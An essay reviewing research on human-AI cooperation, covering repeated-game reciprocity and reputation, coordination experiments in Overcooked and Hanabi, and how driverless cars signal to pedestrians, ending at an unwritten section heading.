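# Whether Cooperation Between People and AI Needs New Signals and Norms, or Can Use the Ones People Already Have

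## The question, and how people sustain cooperation with one another

Cooperation, as economists and biologists use the word, is behaviour that leaves several parties better off than if each had pursued only its own interests. People sustain it by repaying favours and slights, sharing news of who is reliable, making promises, signing contracts, and showing disapproval when someone jumps a queue. AI agents, programs that choose and carry out actions with some independence, now act as drivers, negotiators, advisers and customer-service staff, and so take part in many of the same dealings. The question is which of these familiar methods still work when one partner is an AI agent.

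A driverless car has to cross several lanes of heavy traffic to reach its exit, and a woman is driving in the next lane. If she eases off and the car passes through the gap, its passengers make their exit and she is rid of a vehicle that would otherwise brake and hesitate beside her. But she loses if the car takes the gap and then crawls in front of her, and the passengers lose, perhaps badly, if she closes the gap as the car starts to move across. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), a survey that laid out a research programme for machines that cooperate, describes a similar manoeuvre between two cars, A and B, in which B may make room only if A commits to moving along. Two human drivers would probably settle the matter with an indicator, a glance and a raised hand, but in a driverless car there may be nobody to glance or raise a hand.

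The mechanisms people already use to sustain cooperation may be enough for cooperation with AI. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, review experiments going back to the 1990s in which people applied rules of politeness and reciprocity to computers, knowing that they were computers. Another possibility is that the existing mechanisms will work only if they are adapted. The same review raises the possibility that people expect an artificial partner to cooperate but feel less obliged to cooperate in return, in which case reciprocity could still work but would need support on the human side. A third possibility is that machines need signals and rules that people do not use among themselves, such as a special lamp on a driverless car or a contract that software can read. The answer probably differs from one mechanism to another.

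### Common interest, mixed motives and the Prisoner's Dilemma

How people sustain cooperation depends a good deal on how far they want the same thing. In a common-interest situation, all parties prefer the same outcomes and only need to coordinate, as when two friends look for an evening when both are free. In a mixed-motive situation, their interests partly agree and partly conflict, so each may gain by exploiting the other. For example, the buyer and seller of a used car both want a sale, but they disagree about the price, and the seller knows more about the car's condition.

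Dafoe and colleagues consider the simplest class of games, in which two players have two options each and rank the four outcomes. Of the 144 distinct games of this kind, the overwhelming majority contain some common interest, so pure conflict is rare among them. Yet many of AI's best-known successes up to 2020 were in chess, go and poker, which are games of pure conflict in which cooperation is impossible. Dafoe and colleagues also found that about 10 to 15 per cent of multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers were to work on such games, compared with 2 per cent in economics.

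The standard model of a mixed-motive situation is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, and each earns points that depend on both choices. The numbers below come from *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), which took them from an earlier experiment between people and used them for people playing with an AI chatbot. Each cell shows the points earned by the player whose choice is on the left.

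| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | R = 30 (reward) | S = 0 (sucker's payoff) |
| **Player defects** | T = 37 (temptation) | P = 17 (punishment) |

Defecting earns 37 points instead of 30 against a partner who cooperates, and 17 instead of 0 against one who defects. A player who cares only about points therefore defects whatever the other does, and two such players finish with 17 each when they could have had 30. Better information does not help, since both already know everything about the game.

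### Meeting again

Repetition changes this. Direct reciprocity means cooperating with a partner because that partner will meet you again and can repay or punish you. Suppose that after every round there is a probability δ of another one, and that the partner follows a policy that game theorists call Grim: cooperate until the other player defects once, then defect for ever. A player facing Grim can compare two streams of points:

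Cooperate throughout: R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ)

Defect now: T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ)

Cooperation pays at least as well if R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and rearranging gives the condition

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the payoffs in the table, the threshold is (37 − 30)/(37 − 17) = 7/20, or 0.35. A defector gains 7 points once and then forgoes 13 in every later round, so later rounds need only be moderately likely to deter defection. At the threshold, a pair can expect to play about one and a half rounds in all. Anwar and Georgalos set δ at 0.80, which means five rounds on average.

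Meeting the condition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled 15 experimental papers with 2,415 participants and about 157,000 choices. In the opening round of the seventh repeated game, by which time participants had some practice, 49 per cent cooperated when the condition held, compared with 14 per cent when it did not. So the threat of permanent defection matters, but about half of the participants still opened with a defection when the threat was strong enough in theory to sustain cooperation.

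Part of the reason is that the condition leaves out the sucker's payoff S, because its derivation assumes the partner is certainly playing Grim. Real players can't be certain, and one who cooperates with a habitual defector gets 0 in the first round instead of 17. Dal Bó and Fréchette therefore also use a stricter test, in which cooperation must still be worthwhile when the partner is as likely to defect always as to play Grim. For the payoffs here, that raises the threshold for δ from 0.35 to 24/37, about 0.65. At δ = 0.80, cooperation is worthwhile only if a player puts the chance of facing Grim at about 27 per cent or more.

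The algebra is the same for a human and a machine partner, but people may hold different beliefs about a machine's strategy, which could disrupt direct reciprocity even if the payoffs stay the same. Experience also matters. From the pooled data, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising δ from 0.105 to 0.895 increases cooperation by about 13 percentage points in a person's first repeated game and by about 61 points in the fifteenth. People seem to learn the value of a continuing relationship by having several, and most people have had few with machines. In one of the earliest experiments on the subject, which Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan published in 1978, participants played against a pre-programmed opponent, and cooperation never rose much above a third. Dal Bó and Fréchette mention the artificial opponent as one possible reason for the low figures, but the experimenters also paid a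 prize to the best player instead of paying by the point, so the result is weak evidence about how people cooperate with machines.

### Being known

None of this helps the woman on the motorway, who will almost certainly never meet that car again. Strangers rely on indirect reciprocity, which means they cooperate because other people will learn how they behaved and treat them accordingly.

A small model shows what this requires. Helping costs the helper c and brings the receiver a benefit b, which is larger than c, and everyone has as many chances to give as to receive. People help everybody except those whom they know to have refused help before. Someone who always helps earns b − c for each favour given and received. Someone who never helps saves the cost and still collects b from anyone who has not heard about it. If q is the chance that a partner knows the record, that comes to (1 − q)b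 on average. Helping is the better policy when b − c > (1 − q)b, that is, when

q > c/b.

If a favour costs the giver c = 2 and brings the recipient b = 10, more than one partner in five must know a person's record for cooperation to last. In this helping game the temptation T is b, the reward R is b − c and the punishment P is 0, so the condition for direct reciprocity becomes δ ≥ c/b, where δ is the chance of meeting again. The condition for reputation has the same form, with the chance of being recognised in place of δ. The model favours cooperation by assuming that records are accurate and that strangers get the benefit of the doubt. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022), a survey of more general models, likewise finds that the scope for cooperation depends on what information people have, which rewards and punishments they can carry out, and who deals with whom.

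A good reputation can also lead others to choose someone as a partner. *The psychological foundations of reputation-based cooperation* (Manrique, Zeidler and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes this partner choice from indirect reciprocity, in which others reward a person who has a good reputation. A plumber with good reviews benefits mostly from partner choice. For an AI agent, both raise the difficult question of whose reputation it is. A thousand cars running the same software might share one reputation, and an agent may have none if its owner can delete it and relaunch it under a new name.

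### Four kinds of cooperative ability

People also sustain cooperation by means other than reciprocity and reputation. Dafoe and colleagues divide the abilities that cooperation requires into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions, and most of these other means fit into those four categories.

Understanding means taking proper account of what others will do, and of the beliefs and preferences behind it. Without it, people can fail to cooperate even when cooperating should be easy. Dafoe and colleagues imagine two researchers, one who is happy to work on any problem as long as they work together, and another who prefers a particular problem. If the first doesn't know which problem the second prefers, they may end up working on different ones, which leaves both worse off.

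When several good outcomes are available, partners also need to communicate, which requires common ground, the background knowledge that sender and receiver must share for a message to mean anything. An old friend can act on "the usual place at six," but a stranger can't. Much everyday communication is cheap talk, messages such as "I'll definitely be there" that are free to send and bind nobody. Cheap talk works well when interests agree. Suppose two hunters can catch a stag only together, and each would rather do that than chase hares alone. If one announces "stag," the other has a reason to go for the stag, which gives the speaker a reason to keep his word. Cheap talk works badly in the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Either can announce that he is going straight on, and the other can pretend not to hear. In theory, promises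 have no force in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, but talk does raise cooperation in experiments between people and, as Anwar and Georgalos found, in repeated play with a chatbot.

A commitment makes a person's later choice predictable by removing options or changing their payoffs. A tenant's deposit is an example, since it means that damaging the flat costs the tenant money. An unconditional commitment to cooperate does not solve the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the partner can defect and take 37, leaving the committed player with 0. A commitment to cooperate only if the other party does so too solves it, because the partner then gets 30 for cooperating and 17 for defecting. People find such conditional commitments hard to make alone, as Dafoe and colleagues note, because they must bind themselves to a whole pattern of behaviour, so they usually resort to contracts that both sides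 sign and a court enforces. Reputation can serve some of the same purpose, as collateral that a person loses by cheating.

Dafoe and colleagues use "institutions" broadly to mean the rules and shared expectations within which people cooperate. The simplest are conventions. A convention is one of several workable patterns of behaviour, which people follow because they expect everyone else to. The usual example is driving on the left, though driving on the right would work as well. A norm is a group's informal rule, upheld by approval and sanction. Passengers let others off the train before they board, and those who push in get disapproving looks. Conventions work mainly when people's interests agree, and norms add pressure when those interests diverge. Institutions also include courts, regulators and other formal bodies.

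### Why a machine partner might make a difference

Dafoe and colleagues expected groups that include machines to show "markedly different dynamics" from human ones. Machines can exchange far more information per second, respond faster to one another's strategies and follow the logic of a game more closely than people do. They can also develop languages that nobody else can interpret, and may do well only with partners who play in a particular way. For instance, cars that performed well among other autonomous vehicles had trouble with human drivers who inched forward at intersections.

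In 2020, finding a common language with a machine looked like perhaps the greatest challenge in communication. That view is partly out of date, because a chatbot in 2026 can converse in ordinary English. But fluent English is only one part of common ground, and it doesn't help with commitment.

Dafoe and colleagues' warning about timing holds up better. Because cooperation depends so heavily on inherited vocabularies, precedents and protocols, they feared that the spread of AI systems would accidentally lock in poor conventions. Once everybody expects a pattern, such as driving on one side of the road, nobody gains by departing from it alone, even if all would be better off with another. This argument is based on how conventions work, with no measurement of AI systems behind it, and it applies to both new signals and borrowed ones. Pedestrians may be stuck with a confusing mix of signals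 for decades if every manufacturer invents its own lamp for "I am letting you cross", and machines that simply copy human habits may entrench ones that suit human eyes and reaction times but suit machines poorly.

### Three tests

The mechanisms differ so much that a single answer to whether people can cooperate with AI would be of little use. It is more informative to ask three questions about each mechanism.

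In a common-interest situation, whether people can read the signal may be nearly all that matters. People can easily read a flashing indicator on the driverless car, but they might mistake a slight drift towards the lane marking for a fault.

People may understand a signal but not respond to it when they know that their partner is a machine. A driver can understand a self-driving car's indicator and still refuse to make room for it. The machine penalty, a drop in cooperation or generosity when people believe that their partner is a machine, is a failure of this kind. The evidence conflicts on how general it is. Yasseri and colleagues stress that a study has to separate what a partner does from what people believe it to be, since the two can have opposite effects.

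Whether a mechanism for sustaining cooperation works with an AI depends on whether the AI has the properties the mechanism requires. Grim requires a memory of past defections. Indirect reciprocity requires a stable identity to which a record can attach, and a deposit or a good name restrains only a party with something to lose. Even among living things, these properties are less common than one might suppose. Manrique and colleagues argue that looking after one's own reputation draws on working memory, the ability to pass up an immediate gain, a sense of how one appears to others, and a grasp of norms. Children start to show concern for their reputation at about five. In one experiment, chimpanzees worked harder when a potential competitor was watching but not when a potential partner was, whereas children of four and five worked harder in both cases. An AI agent may have an excellent memory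 but nothing at stake, or it may have a great deal at stake through the firm that owns it but no memory of yesterday's customer. Its designers decide much of what it remembers and what it has at stake.

If a mechanism passes all three tests as it stands, people need nothing new. If it fails one but someone can fix the problem, for instance by giving the agent a permanent identity, adapting the mechanism is enough. There is a case for a new signal or norm only when no such fix is available, or when the new one works so much better that it is worth the trouble of teaching it to everyone.

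## Overcooked and Hanabi: game-playing systems whose conventions people cannot follow

To study whether people and machines understand each other, researchers have mostly used two cooperative games. One is Overcooked, a video game about cooks who share a kitchen. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simplified version for research in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and carry it to a serving counter. Each soup earns both players 20 points. Both can see the whole kitchen. The hard part is deciding who fetches what and keeping out of each other's way.

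The other is Hanabi, a card game in which players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees the partner's hand but not their own. The 50 cards come in five colours and are numbered from 1 to 5. The players try to build one pile of each colour in ascending order, for a maximum of 25 points, and three wrong plays end the game. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one, or spends a hint token to point out every card of one colour or one number in the partner's hand. The pair starts with eight tokens and earns more mainly by discarding, so good players make a hint mean more than its literal content. For example, pointing out a single red card may mean "play that one".

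Both games are common-interest situations because the players share one score, so they need no promises or punishments. If two competent players do badly together, they probably misunderstood each other. In other team games, it is harder to tell how well the players understand each other. For example, mixed teams of people and machines had done well in the video game Dota, but Carroll and colleagues point out that the machines' individual skill may explain those results.

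### How self-play produces private codes

Game-playing systems usually learn through self-play, in which a system plays with copies of itself. A programmer starts with a neural network that acts more or less at random and has two copies play Hanabi together. Suppose one copy happens to hint "red", the other happens to play its second card, and the card fits. The score goes up, and the learning algorithm makes both actions a little more likely in similar situations. The combination then occurs more often and is reinforced each time, until after millions of games "red" means "play your second card".

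*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) gives this code as an example of a convention that disregards what the hint reveals. Blue would have worked as well as red, and a second training run with a different random seed will probably settle on a different code. Further training doesn't remove the code, because once two copies have found a pattern that works, neither has an incentive to explore another one alone (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, 2025).

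Self-play works much better in chess and go than in cooperative games. An opponent who makes an unexpected move usually makes the game easier for the machine, but a partner who does so hurts both players. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a small game in which a machine takes a branch worth 8 points if its partner makes the best reply. The partner makes the other reply, and they get 1 point.

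Cross-play, which pairs separately trained systems, exposes their private codes. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 Hanabi agents with the leading self-play method of the time. The agents averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with their training partners, but only 2.52 with one another. In one case, an agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

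People don't fail like this. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), which proposed the game as a test for AI, notes that people play very well without first agreeing on conventions. Pairs of people on the website hanab.live average 17 points, according to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021).

### Ten levers

Hu and colleagues use a one-move game to explain the problem. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers without talking. If they choose the same lever, both get its reward, and otherwise they get nothing. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

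A pair trained by self-play will settle at random on one of the nine levers that give a reward of 1. Two agents from separate training runs therefore choose the same lever with probability 9 × (1/9) × (1/9) = 1/9, for an average reward of about 0.11. They would receive 0.9 if both chose the odd lever, but self-play never leads to that choice because a pair that can practise together always does better with one of the others.

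The remedy that Hu and colleagues propose, other-play, changes what the training maximises. Write J(π¹, π²) for the average score when the first player follows policy π¹ and the second follows π². The two objectives are then

Self-play: maximise J(π¹, π²)

Other-play: maximise the average of J(π¹, φ(π²)) over all φ in Φ

Here Φ is the set of relabellings that leave the game unchanged, and φ(π²) is the partner's policy after one of them. In the lever game, a relabelling can turn any of the nine equal levers into any other, so an agent that favours one of them matches its partner's choice only one time in nine. The 0.9 lever has a different payoff, so no relabelling can move it, and other-play selects it. The colours in Hanabi are interchangeable, so during training the program shuffles them separately for each player. One player's red may then be the other's blue, and a code that depends on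 red no longer works.

Hu and colleagues applied this to plain self-play and to a version in which the agent also learns to predict whether its own cards are playable.

| Training method | Score with training partner | Score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with prediction task and other-play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

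Other-play barely lowers scores with a familiar partner and raises them a great deal with an unfamiliar one. But shuffling the colours only removes codes that treat colours differently. One of the other-play agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a code that shuffling doesn't remove and that is just as baffling to a newcomer. Someone also has to tell the program which relabellings are harmless. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, note that finding them is computationally hard in general. They got competitive results without them by training a series of agents, each of which learns to play with the previous one.

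Two people might solve the lever game differently. Real levers stand in a row, so both people might choose the one on the far left, much as two friends who lose each other in New York might both think of the same famous meeting place. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that people coordinate this way, but such solutions depend on shared context, and other-play assumes that partners share nothing beyond the rules of the game.

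Off-belief learning attacks the private codes at another point, where the agent interprets a hint. By Bayes' rule, what a player should believe about their own hand after a hint is

P(hand | hint) ∝ P(hint | hand) × P(hand).

A private code affects the agent's beliefs through the first factor on the right. If a partner hints "red" mainly when your second card is playable, then "red" is evidence that your second card is playable. Off-belief learning computes the agent's beliefs as if the partner had chosen all earlier moves at random. The first factor is then about the same for every hand that fits the hint, so the agent learns from "these two cards are red" only that those two cards are red. *Off-Belief Learning* calls the resulting policy grounded, and an agent at this first level mostly plays cards whose colour and number it knows.

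Literal hints are not enough to play Hanabi well, so training continues. The first-level agent tends to give hints that are likely to reveal a playable card. A second-level agent, trained to interpret its partner as a first-level player, can then treat a hint as a sign that the card is worth playing. Higher levels add subtler conventions. A person could follow this reasoning starting from a hint's literal meaning, but could not work out a convention like "red means play your second card" that way.

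### The first tests with people

Carroll and colleagues ran an early test of self-play agents with human partners. They recorded about 16 games between people in each of five small kitchens and trained a network to imitate the players. They then trained an agent by trial and error with this imitation as its partner. They compared this agent with a self-play agent and with one from a small population of agents that had trained with one another. Sixty people recruited online each played all five kitchens with one of the three agents.

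The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the other two in three kitchens and about as high as the better of them in the remaining two. Its advantage across all kitchens was statistically significant (p = 0.01 against self-play), and in some cases it also did better with people than people did with each other. The self-play agent's failures were often obvious. In a kitchen built around a ring-shaped corridor, it usually went round in only one direction, and if someone came the other way it kept colliding with them until they gave way. In another kitchen it used only one of the two pots, and waited for soup from that pot while its human partner filled the other.

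This evidence is decent but not overwhelming. Carroll and colleagues discarded 41 games, some because the recordings were broken and others because the participants, who knew they were playing with an AI, seemed more interested in obstructing it than in completing the task. With all the data included, the advantage over self-play just missed significance (p = 0.06). The imitation of human play was also rather erratic, so training with it may have helped by exposing the agent to more varied situations, whether or not they resembled play with a person. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely but did not rule it out.

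Hu and colleagues had 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts, each play one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, and lost all three lives in 45 per cent and 85 per cent of games respectively. The self-play agent was a relatively good one. It had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, so an agent can score well with agents very similar to it and still be very hard for people to play with.

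People may not prefer an other-play agent as a partner even when they score better with it. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had 29 people play three games with an other-play agent and three with SmartBot, a program that follows hand-written rules. The participants did not know which was which. Their scores with the two partners did not differ significantly (p = 0.709), but they said they trusted SmartBot more, understood it better and preferred playing with it. One participant scored a total of 70 points with the other-play agent and 35 with SmartBot, but still gave SmartBot the strongest preference the questionnaire allowed.

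The 19 participants who considered themselves experienced rated the other-play agent much more harshly than the ten novices did, while both groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, and that an unpredictable partner makes that knowledge useless. "I gave him information and he just throws it away," one player complained. Experienced players also scored higher with SmartBot, but not reliably higher with the other-play agent. I would not conclude much from that contrast, since the correlations between experience and score were similar, at 0.25 and 0.19.

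### How far the gap has closed

Several later agents do much better with people than these early ones. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) compared two Hanabi agents, built with the help of human game records, with human experts who had each spent more than 500 hours on the game. Both the agents and the experts played with a range of strangers, under random usernames so that players could not tell who was a machine. The two agents outscored the experts overall. But when the partner was also an expert, the human experts had a clear lead, although the number of games in each group was small. Their advantage seems to come from what they share with other experts.

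Better scores do not show whether people like these partners. People may have given the other-play agent low ratings in 2021 because they couldn't make sense of it, not because they disliked learned partners in general. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, looked for properties of an agent that predict how people will feel about it. They first measured Hanabi agents without human players, using task performance and quantities from information theory and game theory. They then asked 241 people who had played with AI teammates about their preferences, and checked how closely the measurements correlated with those preferences.

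*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes CoMeDi, an Overcooked agent that trains on several different conventions. In a study with 25 people in the game's ring-shaped kitchen, participants scored higher with CoMeDi than with an expert human partner, with whom they averaged 3.25. The result comes from one kitchen and was only narrowly significant (p = 0.045), but it shows that a machine can sometimes be as good a partner as a skilled person. The participants followed several conventions even in so simple a kitchen.

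Jha and colleagues used no human data at all. Carroll and colleagues had suggested in 2019 that self-play might work better if agents trained on arbitrary kitchens, because they would need more general habits, perhaps the same ones that people use. Jha and colleagues first tested this idea on a simple grid, where two agents start on opposite sides and score when they stand on different green squares. If the grid never changes, one pair learns that the red agent goes up and the blue agent goes down, another pair learns the reverse, and a mixed pair fails. If the starting points and green squares move in every game, agents can't rely on a fixed rule like this. Agents trained this way scored 0.931 with unfamiliar partners on a grid they had never seen, where a perfect partner would have scored 0.955.

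They then trained an agent by self-play in kitchens from a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ layouts. In their study with people, it scored higher than agents trained with a population of partners, and participants rated it the best partner of those tested. The trouble may therefore come from self-play in an environment that varies so little that an arbitrary habit always works, rather than from self-play itself.

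Overcooked is a rather forgiving test, though. A player can watch what the other cook does and work around it, without having to know what a hint means, as a Hanabi player must. *OvercookedV2* (2025) examines why playing with strangers is difficult in the original game and concludes that the game is an inadequate benchmark for that skill. The new version hides information, for instance by letting agents see only one square around them.

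Results for Hanabi were less encouraging. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) created a standard test in which an agent plays 1,000 games with stand-ins for human players. They trained the stand-ins to imitate more than 147,000 games from hanab.live, then improved them through self-play, with a penalty for straying from the human style. The agents they tested included some trained with off-belief learning, some trained against imitations of people, and one based on the language model DeepSeek-R1. They conclude that current methods have significant difficulty producing partners compatible with people.

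The stand-ins resemble one kind of player, because all the games behind them follow the H-group conventions, a collection of hand-crafted strategies that players on the site learn and combine. The 1,858 two-player games that Dizdarević and colleagues released average 23.37 points, far above the 17 reported for pairs on the same site in 2021. None scored below 13, although three mistakes bring the score to zero under their rules, so lost games seem to be missing from the set. A newcomer who had never heard of the H-group would probably struggle with these partners too. The trial entries date from mid-2025, so they are weak evidence of how the language models of late 2026 would do.

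Language models now play Overcooked with people too. *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework* introduced one such design in 2025. Its version of the game runs in real time, with a new step every quarter of a second, which leaves little time for deliberation. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) presents a system that does much of its reasoning in advance and stores it as a tree of rules. The system also predicts what its partner will do next. If a soup is ready and the person seems about to deliver it, the agent starts on the onions for the next one. With human partners in five kitchens, the full system scored higher on average than two reduced versions. The comparison supports the idea that predicting a partner helps, but it can't show how close the system comes to a good human partner.

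The gap has narrowed a good deal in Overcooked, while in Hanabi it depends on the human partner. Machines can now do as well as experts, or better, with a mixed group of strangers, but by 2025 they had not matched what experienced players achieve with partners who know the same conventions.

### Must machines learn human conventions?

The early failures do not show that a machine has to learn the conventions people already have, because the experiments gave people very little chance to learn the machine's. Hu and colleagues told their participants nothing about the agents' strategies and let them play one game with each agent. In Siu and colleagues' 2021 study, participants played three games with each partner and did not know which program it was.

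Even so, people began to adapt. In the 2021 study, scores were significantly higher in the second set of three games than in the first. Carroll and colleagues saw players learn that the self-play agent always left the pot by the same route, and stay out of its way. The gap in performance between the agents was also smaller with real people than with a simulated person, and Carroll and colleagues guess that this is because the simulated person could not learn.

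Human conventions in Hanabi are also invented, and players have to study a system such as the H-group's before they can use it. Siu and colleagues observe that serious players commonly agree on conventions before a game and review their mistakes afterwards. A machine that must play with a stranger at once can do neither. When an expert and a self-play agent fail together, each is using a learned code that the other doesn't know. The scores are evidence that the two codes differ, but they don't establish that the human code is better.

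Machines can also become good partners without human examples. Jha and colleagues' agent was trained without any data from human play, and off-belief learning builds its conventions from the literal meaning of hints. These methods leave less room for arbitrary choices. Their conventions follow more closely from the situation, so a person has some chance of working them out.

There is still a practical case for human conventions. A self-play code is arbitrary, may change whenever the developer retrains the system, and will differ from the codes of other developers' systems. Even Hu and colleagues' 12 agents, which came from the same laboratory and the same method, could hardly play with one another. Someone who dealt with all of them might have to learn 12 codes, whereas each machine would need to learn the human conventions only once. The codes are also hard to write down, because a trained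 network may not follow a simple rule such as "red means play your second card." It may use a hint differently depending on the rest of the game, and no one has written the rules out.

A fixed, published machine convention would avoid much of this. If every Hanabi program used the same short list of hints, people could study it as they study the H-group's. To test this fairly, researchers could teach one group of novices such a list and another group the H-group conventions, give both the same few evenings of practice, and compare their scores with partners that use the system they learned. If the first group scored as well as the second, it would be hard to argue that the conventions have to be human ones.

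## Driverless cars and pedestrians: special lamps or familiar motion

A pedestrian usually has only a few seconds to judge a car she has never seen before, whereas Hanabi players can spend an evening studying a partner's code. If she guesses wrong, she may be killed. At a crossing without traffic lights, she and the driver both want to avoid a collision, but each would rather go first, which resembles a mild game of Chicken. If she can't tell from the car's movement whether the driver will let her cross, she can look for a nod or a wave.

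A driverless car offers neither. A partly automated car may be even more confusing, because the person in the driver's seat can wave her across while the software keeps driving. ADAC, the German motoring club, points out in a position paper that such gestures don't affect what the vehicle does. Automated cars also respond poorly, or not at all, to gestures from people outside.

One remedy is to give the car a new signal, such as a panel that reads "WALK", a moving strip of light or a turquoise lamp. Researchers call these devices external human-machine interfaces, shortened here to "displays". The other remedy is to rely on the car's motion, which pedestrians can already read, and make it clearer, for instance by braking early.

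### What pedestrians go by today

A driverless car has no driver to wave to pedestrians, but this matters less if drivers seldom wave anyway. Lee, Madigan and colleagues observed 701 encounters at six places in three European countries for *Road Users Rarely Use Explicit Communication When Interacting in Today's Traffic* (2021). Drivers rarely honked or flashed their headlights, and both drivers and pedestrians rarely used hand gestures. Pedestrians who answered questions afterwards were more likely to have relied on the vehicle's behaviour than on signals from its driver. *Defining an Evaluation Method for External Human-Machine Interfaces* (2026) also cites earlier research in which pedestrians based their decisions mostly on a vehicle's speed, distance and motion.

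Signals could be rare and still matter in the few encounters where motion is ambiguous. To see how pedestrians respond when no driver is visible, Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Ghost Driver*, hid a driver in a car-seat costume and sent the apparently empty car past 67 people at a crosswalk and a traffic circle. Pedestrians saw no driver but managed the encounter smoothly, except when the car moved into the crosswalk just as they were about to step out. The study was a small proof of concept, and that movement would have alarmed people even with a visible driver. According to *Defining an Evaluation Method for External Human-Machine Interfaces*, Moore and colleagues go further and argue that removing the driver leaves no "social void" for extra communication to fill.

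Pedestrians probably can't always rely on a car's motion alone. Some start looking at the windscreen when the car is about 25 metres away, or two and a half seconds at 36 km/h, according to research cited in *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* (2025). They presumably expect to learn something there. The same paper cites experiments in which displays helped pedestrians understand that a car was yielding, particularly when it was moving slowly or its intention was hard to see. A car moving slowly through a car park looks much the same whether or not it is about to stop, so a pedestrian can learn little from its motion.

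### Making motion easier to read

Motion can carry more information if the machine chooses it with an observer in mind. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguish predictable motion from legible motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it early. The most efficient path is usually predictable, but it may not be legible.

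Their model assumes that people expect a machine to move efficiently, so a path counts as evidence against any goal for which it would be a detour. In simplified form,

P(goal | path so far) ∝ exp(−detour) × P(goal),

where the detour is the cost of the path so far, plus the cheapest way on to the goal, minus the cheapest way there from the start. A legible path makes the probability of the true goal high as soon as possible.

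Suppose a robot hand reaches for one of two cups that stand 20 cm apart. It starts midway between them and 40 cm back, each cup is equally likely to be the goal, and an observer judges the hand's path by its length in centimetres. If the hand heads straight for the right-hand cup, then after 10 cm it has taken a detour of about 1.5 cm if the left-hand cup is the goal, and none if the right-hand cup is. The observer should put the chance of the right-hand cup at 82 per cent. If the hand swings further to the right at first, the detours become 4.5 cm and 1 cm, and the probability rises to 97 per cent, though the whole movement is only about 1 cm longer.

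For a car, the two goals might be to stop at the crossing and to drive through. A car travelling at 36 km/h, 40 metres from the crossing, can stop comfortably by braking evenly over the last 20 metres, but for the first two seconds it looks the same as a car that will drive through. If it starts braking at once, it slows to 27 km/h in those two seconds. Braking early delays the passengers by about two seconds if the car has to stop completely. The delay may be shorter, because a pedestrian who understands sooner can cross sooner.

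This method needs no new convention, since people already expect a car that slows down near a crossing to be yielding. But cars also slow down to turn, to park or to avoid something the pedestrian can't see. If driverless cars slow down for every person near the kerb, slowing will become even weaker evidence that a car has seen someone who wants to cross.

### When a display and the car disagree

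*External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* cites studies in which displays on automated vehicles shortened the time pedestrians took to start crossing and made people more willing to deal with the vehicles. The danger is that a pedestrian may trust the display and stop watching the car.

Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020) tested this in *External Human-Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*. Sixty people each made 50 crossings in a simulator that projected images around them. In most trials with a display, the display lit up when the car was yielding, either a second before it began to brake or a second after. In two trials the display lit up but the car did not yield. The first time this happened, 35 per cent of the participants walked into the road. People who saw the display before the braking crossed earlier in normal trials, as intended, but the failure did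 not mislead them significantly more or less often than the others.

A simulated car can't hurt anyone, so fewer people would probably step in front of a real one. The failure is still instructive, because early braking can't mislead people in quite the same way. Braking is closer to a commitment than lighting a display, which leaves the car just as able to drive on. A car that has slowed from 50 km/h to 15 needs time to regain its speed, and would do much less harm if it hit someone in the meantime.

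A display that tells people to walk can also mislead them when several pedestrians or cars are present. The car may have seen one pedestrian but not a second, who reads the same message from the other pavement. Or it may yield while a human driver in the next lane does not. A car that only slows down gives both pedestrians true information and leaves the decision to them. A display can do the same if it describes the situation instead of giving an instruction. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, has used the display on the roof of its cars to show drivers behind that someone is crossing in front, whom those drivers may be unable to see.

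### What happened when cars steered themselves out of trouble

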